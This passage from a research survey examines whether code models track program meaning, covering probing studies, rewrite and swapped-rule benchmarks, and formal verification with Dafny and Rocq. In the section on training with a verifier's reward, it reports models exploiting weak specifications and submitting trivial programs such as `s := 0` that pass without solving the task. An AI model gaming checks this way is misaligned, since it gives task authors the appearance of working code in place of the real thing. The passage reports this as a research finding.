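Chen and colleagues also compared loops with unrolled versions of the same programs. One of their loops repeats this line four times:

```
a, b = b, a + 1
```

The unrolled version has four copies of the line and no loop. Starting from (3, 4), both versions go through (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5) to (5, 6), so the value of `a` is 5. The unrolled version might seem easier, because the model doesn't have to count the passes. Yet Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on loops:

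| What happened to the right answer | Loop | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Became usable and reached the output | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Became usable but was lost | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Never became usable, and the model settled on a wrong digit | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Never became usable, and no digit stood out | 23.8% | 34.9% |

The probe can first decode the answer at about the same layer in the loop and its unrolled version, and the difference appears in later layers. For programs that update two variables, Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the last few MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each token's hidden state separately. Copying the output of these blocks at layers 25 and 26 from the loop's run into the unrolled version's run closed 83% of the gap in the model's support for the right digit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers.

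In the control, copying the output of one block, at layer 26, from an unrelated program closed 30% of the gap and corrected no answers. Copying the same block from the matching loop, which is the fair comparison, closed 60% and corrected one answer. So the matching program matters, but much of the effect on the final answers comes from changing two layers at once.

The two versions of the program have the same starting values, updates and result, so a model whose internal computation depended only on what a program does would process them the same way. In this model, however, the way the program is written affects whether an answer that can be read from the model's internal states becomes one the model can use.

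Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring an effect of training by comparing Qwen2.5-Coder with plain Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The Coder models more often carry a usable answer through to the output, especially for loops and function calls, but they still fail in all the same ways. The two series differ in how much they specialise in code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of execution feedback. On a sample of 200 CRUXEval functions, the 7-billion-parameter Coder model got 50.5% right and the plain model 49.0%, a difference of three functions.

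### Values that are already in the prompt

A probe can also succeed because the value it is trained to predict appears in the prompt. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) ran solutions to short Python tasks and recorded the variables' final values. They tried to read those values from the hidden states of four code models, focusing on cases the models got wrong.

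None of the four probes was reliably better than guessing among the values already in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. In three of the four models, the probe was right between 28% and 37% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among all ten possible values.

In two further tests, the models' hidden states also revealed values stated in the prompt better than values that had to be computed. In a task about the contents of boxes, probes recovered the boxes' initial contents, which the prompt stated, much better than their contents after later changes (54–87% against 0–29%). On CRUXEval functions, the hidden state at the answer position revealed the function's input at 13 to 16 times the chance rate, but its computed output at only 3 to 5 times. The CRUXEval test is weak evidence about errors, though, because the models made only 7 to 12 and the preregistered plan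 required at least 40.

Probes did better on a simpler task, in which six models tracked a variable through Python programs that never contained the right value as text. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the right value at about six to nine times the baseline rate. But the probe never outperformed the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second, so it didn't uncover knowledge that was missing from those scores.

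### Recall during training on test results

Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. They used public checkpoints from 2,400 steps of training Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. They tested it on word pairs instead of programs. Each prompt contained a list of ten pairs, for example `lock` with `balance`, followed by some distracting words and a question about one of the pairs. The model's recall fell from 59.0% to 51.0% during training. A probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend.

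The evidence is too thin to conclude that the model kept the information but became worse at using it. With 300 trials per checkpoint, a fall of eight percentage points is only about twice its standard error if the trials are independent, and there was only one training run. In a separate measurement in the same paper, the accuracy of a refitted probe did fall, from 86.4% to 79.2%. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the absence of a detectable trend doesn't prove that the encoded information stayed constant.

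In that second measurement, the score of a probe fitted to the original model and then left unchanged fell further, to 71.4%. Training had evidently changed the hidden states so that the old probe fit them less well. Comparing a model before and after execution training therefore requires fitting a new probe to each version, because otherwise information that was only rearranged could appear lost.

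Even a solid result about word pairs would be weak evidence about how a model tracks program state. To answer the question about `lock`, the model has to find that word in the prompt and copy its partner. When the summing program starts with n = 3, the final value 6 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to compute it. Following a program also involves looking up stored values, since the line `s = s + n` requires the current values of both variables. But a model could get worse at recalling word pairs while getting better at addition or at keeping its place in a loop.

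Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that they can't attribute a change to any particular training objective, because they compared checkpoints that others had trained. They also disclose that the paper's source package lacks the raw data and analysis script behind the word-pair results, and that the original summary of those results was transcribed from a measurement log. Other researchers therefore can't yet fully reproduce the fall in recall.

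### Probing CodeRL+

Jiang and colleagues probed three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: the original model, one trained with ordinary GRPO on test results, and one trained with CodeRL+, which adds exercises in predicting variables' final values. They had each model write solutions to HumanEval problems, ran the solutions, and recorded the final value of every numerical variable. They fed each program back into the model that had written it and trained linear probes to predict each variable's final value from the hidden state at its last occurrence in the code.

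Jiang and colleagues scaled the values within each problem to a range from −1 to 1 and measured the mean squared error of the predictions. The CodeRL+ model had a lower error than the other two models at every layer, most noticeably in the middle layers. They conclude that its hidden states capture execution better.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the three models were processing different programs. CodeRL+ may write code whose variables are easier to predict. In the summing loop, for example, n always ends at 0, so a probe can predict it without any information about the run. In a solution that counts up instead, the counter would end at a different value for each input.

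The split between training and test data is another weakness. Jiang and colleagues put about 80% of each problem's examples in the probe's training set and the rest in its test set, so the probe could learn which values are typical for a problem and use them on the test examples. They don't report a control task or a test with shuffled values.

The meaning of the probing results also depends on what the model was given alongside the code, and the paper's description of the probing step mentions only the program. If the program's input was missing, the hidden states couldn't contain values that depended on it, and the probe could have learned only typical values. If the original prompt was included, it also contained the expected output, which is often the final value of a variable.

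The CodeRL+ exercises reward the same final values that the probes read, so a better encoding of them would show only that training directly on variable values affects the hidden states. Jiang and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about whether GRPO on test results alone changed the encoding. They also didn't intervene on the hidden states to test whether the models use the information the probes read.

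### Probes for correctness and for variables' roles

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a program is correct. They usually report an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, using only the hidden state at the end of the problem description. Description length alone gives 0.657, and removing its linear effect lowers the probe's AUC to 0.842. The model hadn't written any code at that point, so the probe can't have been decoding the state of a finished program. It may have been detecting how hard the problem was for the model.

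Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this by comparing solutions to the same problem. When they trained their predictors on one programming language and tested them on another, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems but only 0.58 to 0.64 within a single problem. The predictors had mostly learned which problems the models tend to fail.

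Their experiments also show that part of a model's hidden state can control its verdict on a program without reliably indicating whether that verdict is right. In gpt-oss-20b, they found a small part of the hidden state that determined whether the model called a program correct. Swapping this part between two programs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But a probe on the same part, at the same layers, was barely better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was right.

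In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), probes on the hidden states of agents that repair real software predicted whether the current code passes its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. The AUC fell to 0.50 with shuffled labels, so the probes weren't creating the signal themselves, but this control doesn't rule out that they were detecting how hard the task was. The probes could also predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead, which might reflect planning but could also be explained by hidden states that encode task difficulty.

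A variable's role is closer to program meaning than overall correctness is. In the summing loop, s gathers a total and n steps through a predictable sequence. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* that probes could distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it, with an AUC of about 0.91. Renaming the variable made little difference. When an edit removed the role, the probes scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81% to 88% of pairs, but they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

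Vasson and colleagues then added directions associated with these roles to the models' hidden states while the models wrote code. This often changed the variables' roles in the code, but made the code less likely to be correct. When success also required the program to pass its tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. The results are good evidence that models encode something about what variables do, but they don't show that models rely on this encoding to write working programs.

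### What a before-and-after test would need

Execution training could create a new encoding of program state or make an existing one more usable. Research outside code execution makes the second possibility plausible. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model kept about 68% of the attention heads in its original circuit for a task after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that most features are present both before and after either kind of training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing circuit for tracking entities.

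Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by extending the comparison of real and shuffled outputs suggested for the history criterion. They would add a third run on the programs alone, give all three runs the same amount of training, and repeat each with different random seeds. The 8-billion-parameter models that Meta's team trained with and without traces for *CWM* already come close to the runs with real outputs and with programs alone. For test rewards, the control could be a run that gives rewards at random, whether or not an attempt passes.

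Researchers should then give all the resulting models the same new programs and have them answer without writing out steps. Ravulapalli and Chadha add that the prompt must not contain the target values, the models must make enough errors to study, and the probe must be compared with the model's own output scores. Researchers should fit new probes to every model, hold out whole programs from the probes' training data, search many tokens and layers, and test the probes under altered rules, as Jin and Rinard did with their robot programs.

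Finally, the experiment has to test whether each model uses the values it encodes. Consider these two programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `x = 3` | `x = 4` |
| Second line | `y = x + 4` | `y = x + 5` |
| Third line | `z = y - 2` | `z = y - 2` |

In A, y is 7 and z is 5. In B, y is 9. Suppose we run the model on A but replace the hidden state at the end of the second line with the one from B. If that state supplies the computed value of y, the model should now answer 7. If it supplies only the value of x, and the model then applies A's rule, the answer should be 6. An unchanged answer of 5 would suggest that the model doesn't use this hidden state or that it also stores the value elsewhere. An answer of 7 could also mean that the state carried the unevaluated sum 4 + 5, so we should repeat the swap at later layers, where fewer layers remain for adding the numbers.

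If training on real results both made y easier for probes to read and made these swaps more effective, while training on code alone or on shuffled results did neither, that would be strong evidence that execution feedback had improved the model's representation of program state. If only the swaps became more effective, the training would have taught the model to make better use of values it already encoded. If only the probes improved, the model might not use the extra information to produce its answers.

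## Do models follow a program's meaning when its surface misleads?

Researchers can separate what a program looks like from what it does in two ways. They can rewrite the text so that the program still behaves as before, or they can keep the text and change the rules of the language. A model that goes by meaning should give the same answer in the first case and usually a different one in the second. Rewriting tests the invariance criterion. Changing the rules tests the part of the inference criterion that concerns newly stated rules. (Jin and Rinard also changed the rules, but to check their probes.)

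### Rewriting the program

This function adds up a list:

```
def f(nums):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        s = s + nums[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

The next version takes the last pass out of the loop and runs it separately:

```
def f(nums):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        s = s + nums[i]
        i = i + 1
    if len(nums) > i:
        s = s + nums[i]
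        i = i + 1
    return s
```

Both return 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 0 for an empty list. The pair is a simplified version of an example of partial loop unrolling in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025). They also turned `for` loops into `while` loops, gave variables random names, mirrored comparisons, and swapped the branches of `if` statements while negating their conditions. They then asked nine models to predict outputs on LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

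Scores fall sharply after unrolling, but much of the drop may come from how they are counted. Gemini 3, for example, fell from 100% to 29.6% on LiveCodeBench, and all nine models, weak or strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores on both benchmarks. The scores are shares of a benchmark's programs, and unrolling works only on programs with a suitable loop. If about 30% of the programs have one, a perfect model would score about 30%. The paper doesn't report how many programs each rewrite could be applied to.

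Renaming can be applied to almost any program, and most models scored higher on the renamed programs. Qwen2.5-Coder, for instance, rose from 62.6% to 76.6% on LiveCodeBench. The improvement might also come from how answers were counted, since each program had up to two renamed versions and a model may have needed to get only one right. Still, names affected individual answers. SemCoder correctly traced a short function that used a set called `arr`, but failed when the set was called `eAJMfVcq`.

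Averages can hide such changes. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports that renaming raised one model's accuracy on hardware code by 9.8 points, even though the model then failed on 19.5% of the problems it had previously got right. When redundant parentheses were added instead, the same model failed on 27% of the problems it had previously got right.

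Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval. They restructured the functions, for example by inserting code that never runs, and separately replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones from other Python projects. Here are seven of the models:

| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
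| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 62.6% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

Most of the losses are small, so these models don't depend much on a program's original wording. GPT-5.2 lost much more, but the rewriting may not be the cause, because its score also dropped to 76.2% on the *unaltered* programs when it was prompted to track types and report exceptions. It may have memorised the benchmark in its usual form, or something else may have differed between the runs.

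The two experiments also contradict each other. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's test on CRUXEval, renaming barely changed GPT-5.2's score (86.0% before, 87.0% after) but lowered Gemini 3's by more than ten points. These results evidently depend too much on the set-up to show how robust either model is.

### Do models trained on execution lose less?

SemCoder, which learned from prose descriptions of program runs, is the only one of the nine models that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describe as trained to simulate execution. The counting problem should affect all models alike, so we can still compare how much of its original CRUXEval score each model kept. Here is SemCoder next to two other code models with about 7 billion parameters:

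| Rewrite | SemCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` loop to `while` loop | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Mirrored comparison | 59% | 61% | 57% |
| Exchanged branches | 60% | 56% | 65% |
| Unrolled loop | 25% | 27% | 29% |

SemCoder shows no advantage here, though on LiveCodeBench it kept slightly more of its performance than both other models on two of the four rewrites. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways, and SemCoder had one attempt at each program while the other two could retry after a wrong answer.

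Spiess and colleagues tested distilled models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, whose own training included rewards for passing tests. Imitating R1 made the 8-billion-parameter version, which started from Llama 3.1, far better than Llama at predicting outputs, but hardly changed the share of its score it lost when the surface changed. It kept about 93% of its score under both kinds of rewriting, and Llama kept about 91%.

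### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

A model can also compare two programs directly. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages, half of them equivalent. In one inequivalent pair, the C programs differ only in the condition of an `if`. One condition checks whether two different variables have the same address, which is never true, and the other is simply `true`, so only the second program runs the code inside. In an equivalent pair, one assembly program counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the other uses a built-in instruction.

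The benchmark defines equivalence differently for C and CUDA programs. Two C programs must pass through matching states, as an operational account of meaning might require, while two CUDA programs, which run on graphics processors, need only produce matching results.

Random guessing would get 50% right. The 17 models averaged 76.4% when only variable names had changed, but 52.4% on the CUDA pairs. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, correctly classified 90.5% of the inequivalent CUDA pairs and 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The inequivalent pairs came from different programs, while the equivalent pairs were versions of the same computation that a compiler had heavily rearranged. A model that labelled programs as inequivalent whenever their text looked different would make this kind of error.

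Similar texts misled o3-mini in the other direction. It correctly judged one pair of CUDA programs equivalent, but gave the same answer after Li and colleagues deleted an instruction that stops threads from reading data too early. After a hint about the missing instruction, it changed its answer and explained the fault accurately.

The published version, *EquiBench* (2025), covers 19 models and reports best scores of 63.8% and 76.2% in the two hardest categories. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2025), Maveli, Vergari and Cohen found that the models they tested did only slightly better at this task than classical text-matching scores.

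One comparison in *EquiBench* favours training with rewards. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained from the same base model, but R1 scored 73.5% overall against V3's 65.0% and led in all six categories. Asking V3 to reason step by step lowered its score slightly. However, R1's rewards came from mathematics as well as code, so the lead can't be attributed to execution feedback alone.

### Keeping the program and changing the language

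Thimmaiah and colleagues took the second approach with their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench. Its programs use a small C-like language with whole numbers, assignments, branches and loops. The prompt contains a program, the language's grammar and its rules in formal notation, and the model has to give the final value of every variable. The rules are written either as a small-step semantics in Plotkin's style, which has a separate rule for each elementary step, or in K, which rewrites larger pieces of a program at once.

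In the swapped version of the language, familiar operators trade meanings: `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, and `==` means "is not equal to" while `!=` means "is equal to". Take the expression `((10 - 3) + 2)`:

| How the model reads it | Inner result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| By the usual rules | 7 | 9 |
| By the swapped rules | 13 | 11 |
| Swaps only `+` | 7 | 5 |
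| Swaps only `-` | 13 | 15 |

Only 11 is correct, and each wrong answer indicates a different mistake. The summing program changes even more, because its loop now runs only while n *is* 0. If n starts at 3, the loop never begins and s stays at 0.

Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered. The model then has no familiar meanings to suppress, but it has to work out what every symbol means from the rules.

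First, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation. In a multiple-choice test, most of them matched rules to their plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even when the rules were altered. The table shows how often each of the 11 models correctly predicted the final state of short human-written programs. The first four are ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and the rest are reasoning models.

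| Model | Usual rules, small-step | New symbols, small-step | Swapped, small-step | Swapped, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 41% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 48% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 58% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 89% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
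| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

In the paper's abstract, accuracy reaches up to 90% and falls by as much as 40 to 60 points. The drops are larger in these detailed results, where several models lost over 80 points under the swapped rules. Six models got fewer than one program in ten right in both notations. We would expect such scores from a model that ran the programs by the usual rules, but the scores alone don't prove that these models did so.

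QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs when the rules were in K notation but only 7% when they were in small-step notation, so it can sometimes set aside the usual meaning of `+`. The small-step rules worked better for o3-mini.

The benchmark also has two sets of longer programs. The first contains contest solutions translated by a language model, with a median length of 106 lines. The second contains random programs generated by a fuzzer, with a median length of nearly 800 lines. The table gives the small-step results for the two strongest models.

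| Programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, usual rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped | GPT-5-mini, usual rules | GPT-5-mini, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 99% | 98% | 100% | 79% |
| Translated | 94% | 87% | 95% | 65% |
| Fuzzer-generated | 69% | 39% | 55% | 17% |

With K rules, Gemini's score dropped even further on the fuzzer-generated programs, from 69% to 26%. A model that follows a new rule in a short program evidently may not follow it in a long one. If a model occasionally reverts to the old meaning, a long program gives it many more chances to do so, and a single lapse can make the final state wrong.

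In a separate task, models only had to identify which rules apply, in programs whose variables don't change until the last step. The swap lowered accuracy less here, which suggests that picking out the right rule is easier than calculating with it. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B fell from 79% to 66% with K rules, while its accuracy on final states fell from 93% to 21%.

The hardest task was to write out the whole run, listing every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models ever got one completely right, even on the short programs. Gemini had the best score, 35% under both altered versions of the language, and scored slightly lower under the usual rules, at 32%. Gemini's difficulty was evidently in producing a long, exact record and had little to do with unfamiliar rules.

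All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tests open-source models on an easier question. The model only has to say whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. For example, if n is 0, `i / n` is an error under the usual rules, but under the swapped rules it is a harmless multiplication and `i * n` is the error. The models still did especially badly under altered rules, and they got worse as programs became more complex. So the length of the required answer can't fully explain the earlier failures.

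### Habit, or the ordinary cost of breaking one

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations learned in training instead of the rules they are given. The results mostly support this, but they don't show that the models fail to understand ordinary code. Experienced programmers might have trouble with a swapped `+` too. Similarly, people who know their colours are still slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue.

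The version with new symbols helps separate the effect of unfamiliar symbols from the effect of conflict with the symbols' usual meanings. The DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B dropped from 95% to 77% when the symbols were unfamiliar, and to 3% when familiar symbols had the wrong meaning. So the conflict caused most of the drop, though unfamiliarity also contributed. Part of the smaller drop might come from tokenization, because each rare letter takes up several tokens. Marinov and colleagues therefore chose single-token symbols.

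Researchers would need to test people on the same programs to learn how much of the larger loss comes from the ordinary difficulty of overriding a habit, and Thimmaiah and colleagues report no human scores. The nearest evidence is on renaming. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite a 2019 experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, which found that programmers take longer to understand code with shorter variable names. That finding is about time, so it can't be compared directly with the models' wrong answers.

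A fair comparison would give programmers the rule sheet, pen and paper, some practice and plenty of time. It would also count how many of the wrong answers, from both people and models, would be correct under the usual rules. I suspect programmers would slip occasionally but get most short programs right. If so, it would be hard to attribute a 3% score, from a model that can write out its reasoning, to a weakness that people share. Gemini's 98% already shows that language models can do much better.

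Execution feedback in its usual form may strengthen the habit. In ordinary Python, `+` between two numbers always adds, so a model gains nothing by checking the rule for it. *Code over Words* (2026) describes a different kind of training for models that write simulations of grid worlds. The examples come in pairs with identical grids but contradictory rules, so a model must use the rules to get both right. Developers could similarly reward code models for following stated rules by running the same program through two interpreters with different rules and showing the model the rules each time.

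### What closed models cannot show

Neither Gemini's success nor GPT-5.2's losses show whether training on execution helps, because Google and OpenAI don't disclose the full mixture of data and rewards behind these models. Gemini's score might come from traces, test rewards, mathematics, size or longer reasoning. The model might also have learned from ordinary source code that symbols can change their meaning, since languages such as C++ and Python let programmers redefine `+`. A model that fails a hard test may still have gained a great deal from execution feedback, or it may have had very little such training.

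Closed models may also have been trained on the test. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that LiveCodeBench came out in 2024, well before GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so near-perfect scores on the original programs could partly reflect memorization. That would also exaggerate the drop in scores when the programs are rewritten.

Comparing closely related open models narrows the possible explanations a little. With new symbols, Qwen2.5 32B scored 33%, its DeepSeek-distilled version 77% and QwQ 32B 86%. The two later models were trained using test rewards, either directly or by imitating a model that was, but their training also covered mathematics and long written reasoning. Any of the three could have taught them to follow a rule sheet more carefully.

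Meta's 8-billion-parameter models, trained with and without traces, would allow a closer comparison, but Thimmaiah and colleagues didn't test them. The new symbols would probably be a better test than the swapped operators, because models of that size might score near zero on the swapped operators however they were trained.

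## Can models justify conclusions about programs without running them?

Running `total` on a million inputs leaves infinitely many others unchecked. To justify the claim that it is correct on every input, a model needs a proof, and under the inference criterion, models must defend their claims this way. Symbolic execution traces also cover many inputs at once, but a tool does the reasoning. With a program verifier, the model has to supply the argument, and the verifier checks it mechanically, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

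### What a verifier checks

Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write claims about a program next to its code. Here is the summing program in Dafny. Dafny doesn't let a method change its inputs, so the loop counts down a copy, `m`.

```
method Total(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0                // the caller must guarantee this
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2   // the method promises this
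{
  s := 0;
  var m := n;
  while m != 0
    invariant m >= 0
    invariant 2 * s + m * (m + 1) == n * (n + 1)
    decreases m                  // the reason the loop ends
  {
    s := s + m;
    m := m - 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The lines above the loop's body are hints for the proof, and the longer invariant is the one from the Hoare-logic proof, doubled to avoid fractions. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that automatic solvers do much of the logical reasoning, but users often still have to supply invariants and `decreases` clauses.

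Dafny verifies the method without running it. It turns the annotations into statements about all integers and uses a solver to prove them. The solver must show that both invariants hold when the loop starts and after every pass, that they imply the specified result when the loop ends, and that m can't decrease forever.

Without the `requires` line, the proof fails at the start of the loop because m could be −3. So Dafny detects the infinite loop without running the program on that input.

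The proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) require more work from the author. In Lean, we could define the sum recursively and prove the formula by induction, showing that it holds for 0 and that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof.

### What passes a test and what passes a proof

Sun, Barrett and Koyejo argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that passing a test suite cannot guarantee correctness in general, however much effort goes into the suite. A proof can, but only for what the specification requires. The next table compares the earlier tests for 0, 1 and 3 with the full specification and with a weak one that requires only a result of at least 0. Every row except the second uses the best invariants available for its program.

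| Program | Three tests | `ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2` | `ensures s >= 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing loop | passes | accepted | accepted |
| Summing loop without invariants | passes | rejected | rejected |
| Loop that multiplies | passes | rejected | accepted |
| Summing loop with lines swapped | fails | rejected | accepted |
| `s := 0` and no loop | fails | rejected | accepted |

A program that ignores its input satisfies the weak specification as well as a correct one does. A contradictory `requires` line is worse, because no input satisfies it, so every program passes. Similarly, a test that calls a function but asserts nothing accepts any program that doesn't crash. Before reinforcement learning, the agent that Mohsin and colleagues trained typically wrote such tests.

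Testing and verification also differ in what a rejection means. If the expected value is right, a failed test identifies an input on which the program is wrong. A failed verification may mean that the program is wrong, that the invariants are missing, or that the solver stopped without an answer, as in the second row. So a reward for verified code depends on how well the model writes hints as well as on whether its program is correct.

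### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash.

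The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them. The guarantee holds within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, for a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

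This is a strong result about a limited property. A proof that `total` never crashes would also hold for the version that multiplies instead of adding, unless the fuzz test asserted the correct sum. Claude also didn't have to decide what to prove, because the project automatically converted the fuzz tests into specifications.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version.

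The work took a few weeks, but the number of attempts Rocq rejected can't be judged from the length of the accepted proofs. Claude also failed on some targets, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing without proofs. Other projects give a rough idea of the effort. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, report 1,595 agent sessions for parts of one decompression library. In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports about six billion tokens of output for a proof of 13 million lines. That is roughly 460 tokens per line, far more than a typical line contains, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, coordination and failed attempts.

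The project used execution again when it turned to Python. It produced an interpreter for part of the language and a proof that the interpreter conforms to a formal semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The proof can't show that the semantics matches CPython itself, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both its interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining differences as known edge cases.

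### Training on a verifier's verdict

A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The training works the same way as with execution feedback, though the reward isn't strictly execution feedback because the program is never run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used GRPO to train open-source models to write verified Dafny code for tasks adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

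The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But Tan examined the programs and found that many of the gains were suspect, because the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed tasks with inadequate specifications and let the models revise their code using the verifier's messages. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since both the tasks and the number of attempts changed, but the second is much better evidence of progress in verification.

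Weak tests did far less harm in the experiment with about three tests per task, where the share of wrong programs among the rewarded attempts didn't grow. The table of programs suggests that one reason may be that a loose specification can accept an easy solution like `s := 0` for every input, while the same program fails even three simple tests because they check for exact values.

A model that exploits a specification may still reason well about code. If it submits `s := 0` for the specification `s >= 0`, it may have correctly inferred that the program satisfies the specification, or it may just have learned that trivial programs often earn a reward. The verifier accepts the program in either case, even though it isn't what the task's author wanted.

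### Does the understanding belong to the model or the checker?

On an inferentialist view, understanding a claim largely means knowing what would justify it. An invariant justifies the claim that the summing program works for every n ≥ 0, so a model that finds one has found the reason for the claim, which the kernel doesn't do. Mathematicians also depend on checkers, but people don't conclude that only the checker understands the proof. In 1993, for example, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles needed a year to close it.

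Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a reason to be less impressed. It doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, he writes, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Tan mentions that Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving system, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs on its hardest problems. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds one time in 10,000 would find a proof about 92% of the time. Anyone who saw only the accepted proof would think the model was an expert.

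Tan's experiments in Lean show how much the pass rate can depend on the search. A system that split problems into parts and used Lean's messages to guide repairs raised the pass rate on a small pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. The base model's weights didn't change, so the improvement can't come from the model understanding programs better.

Still, one success in 10,000 is far better than random text would achieve, so the model must supply some of the understanding. How much the checker contributes depends on the tool. A kernel only checks steps, while Dafny's solver also finds many of them, so a Dafny proof is weaker evidence about the model than a Lean proof in which the model wrote the steps itself. A proof found through thousands of rejections is evidence about the model and checker together, and finding out what the model can do alone requires other tests.

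### Tests that would separate the two readings

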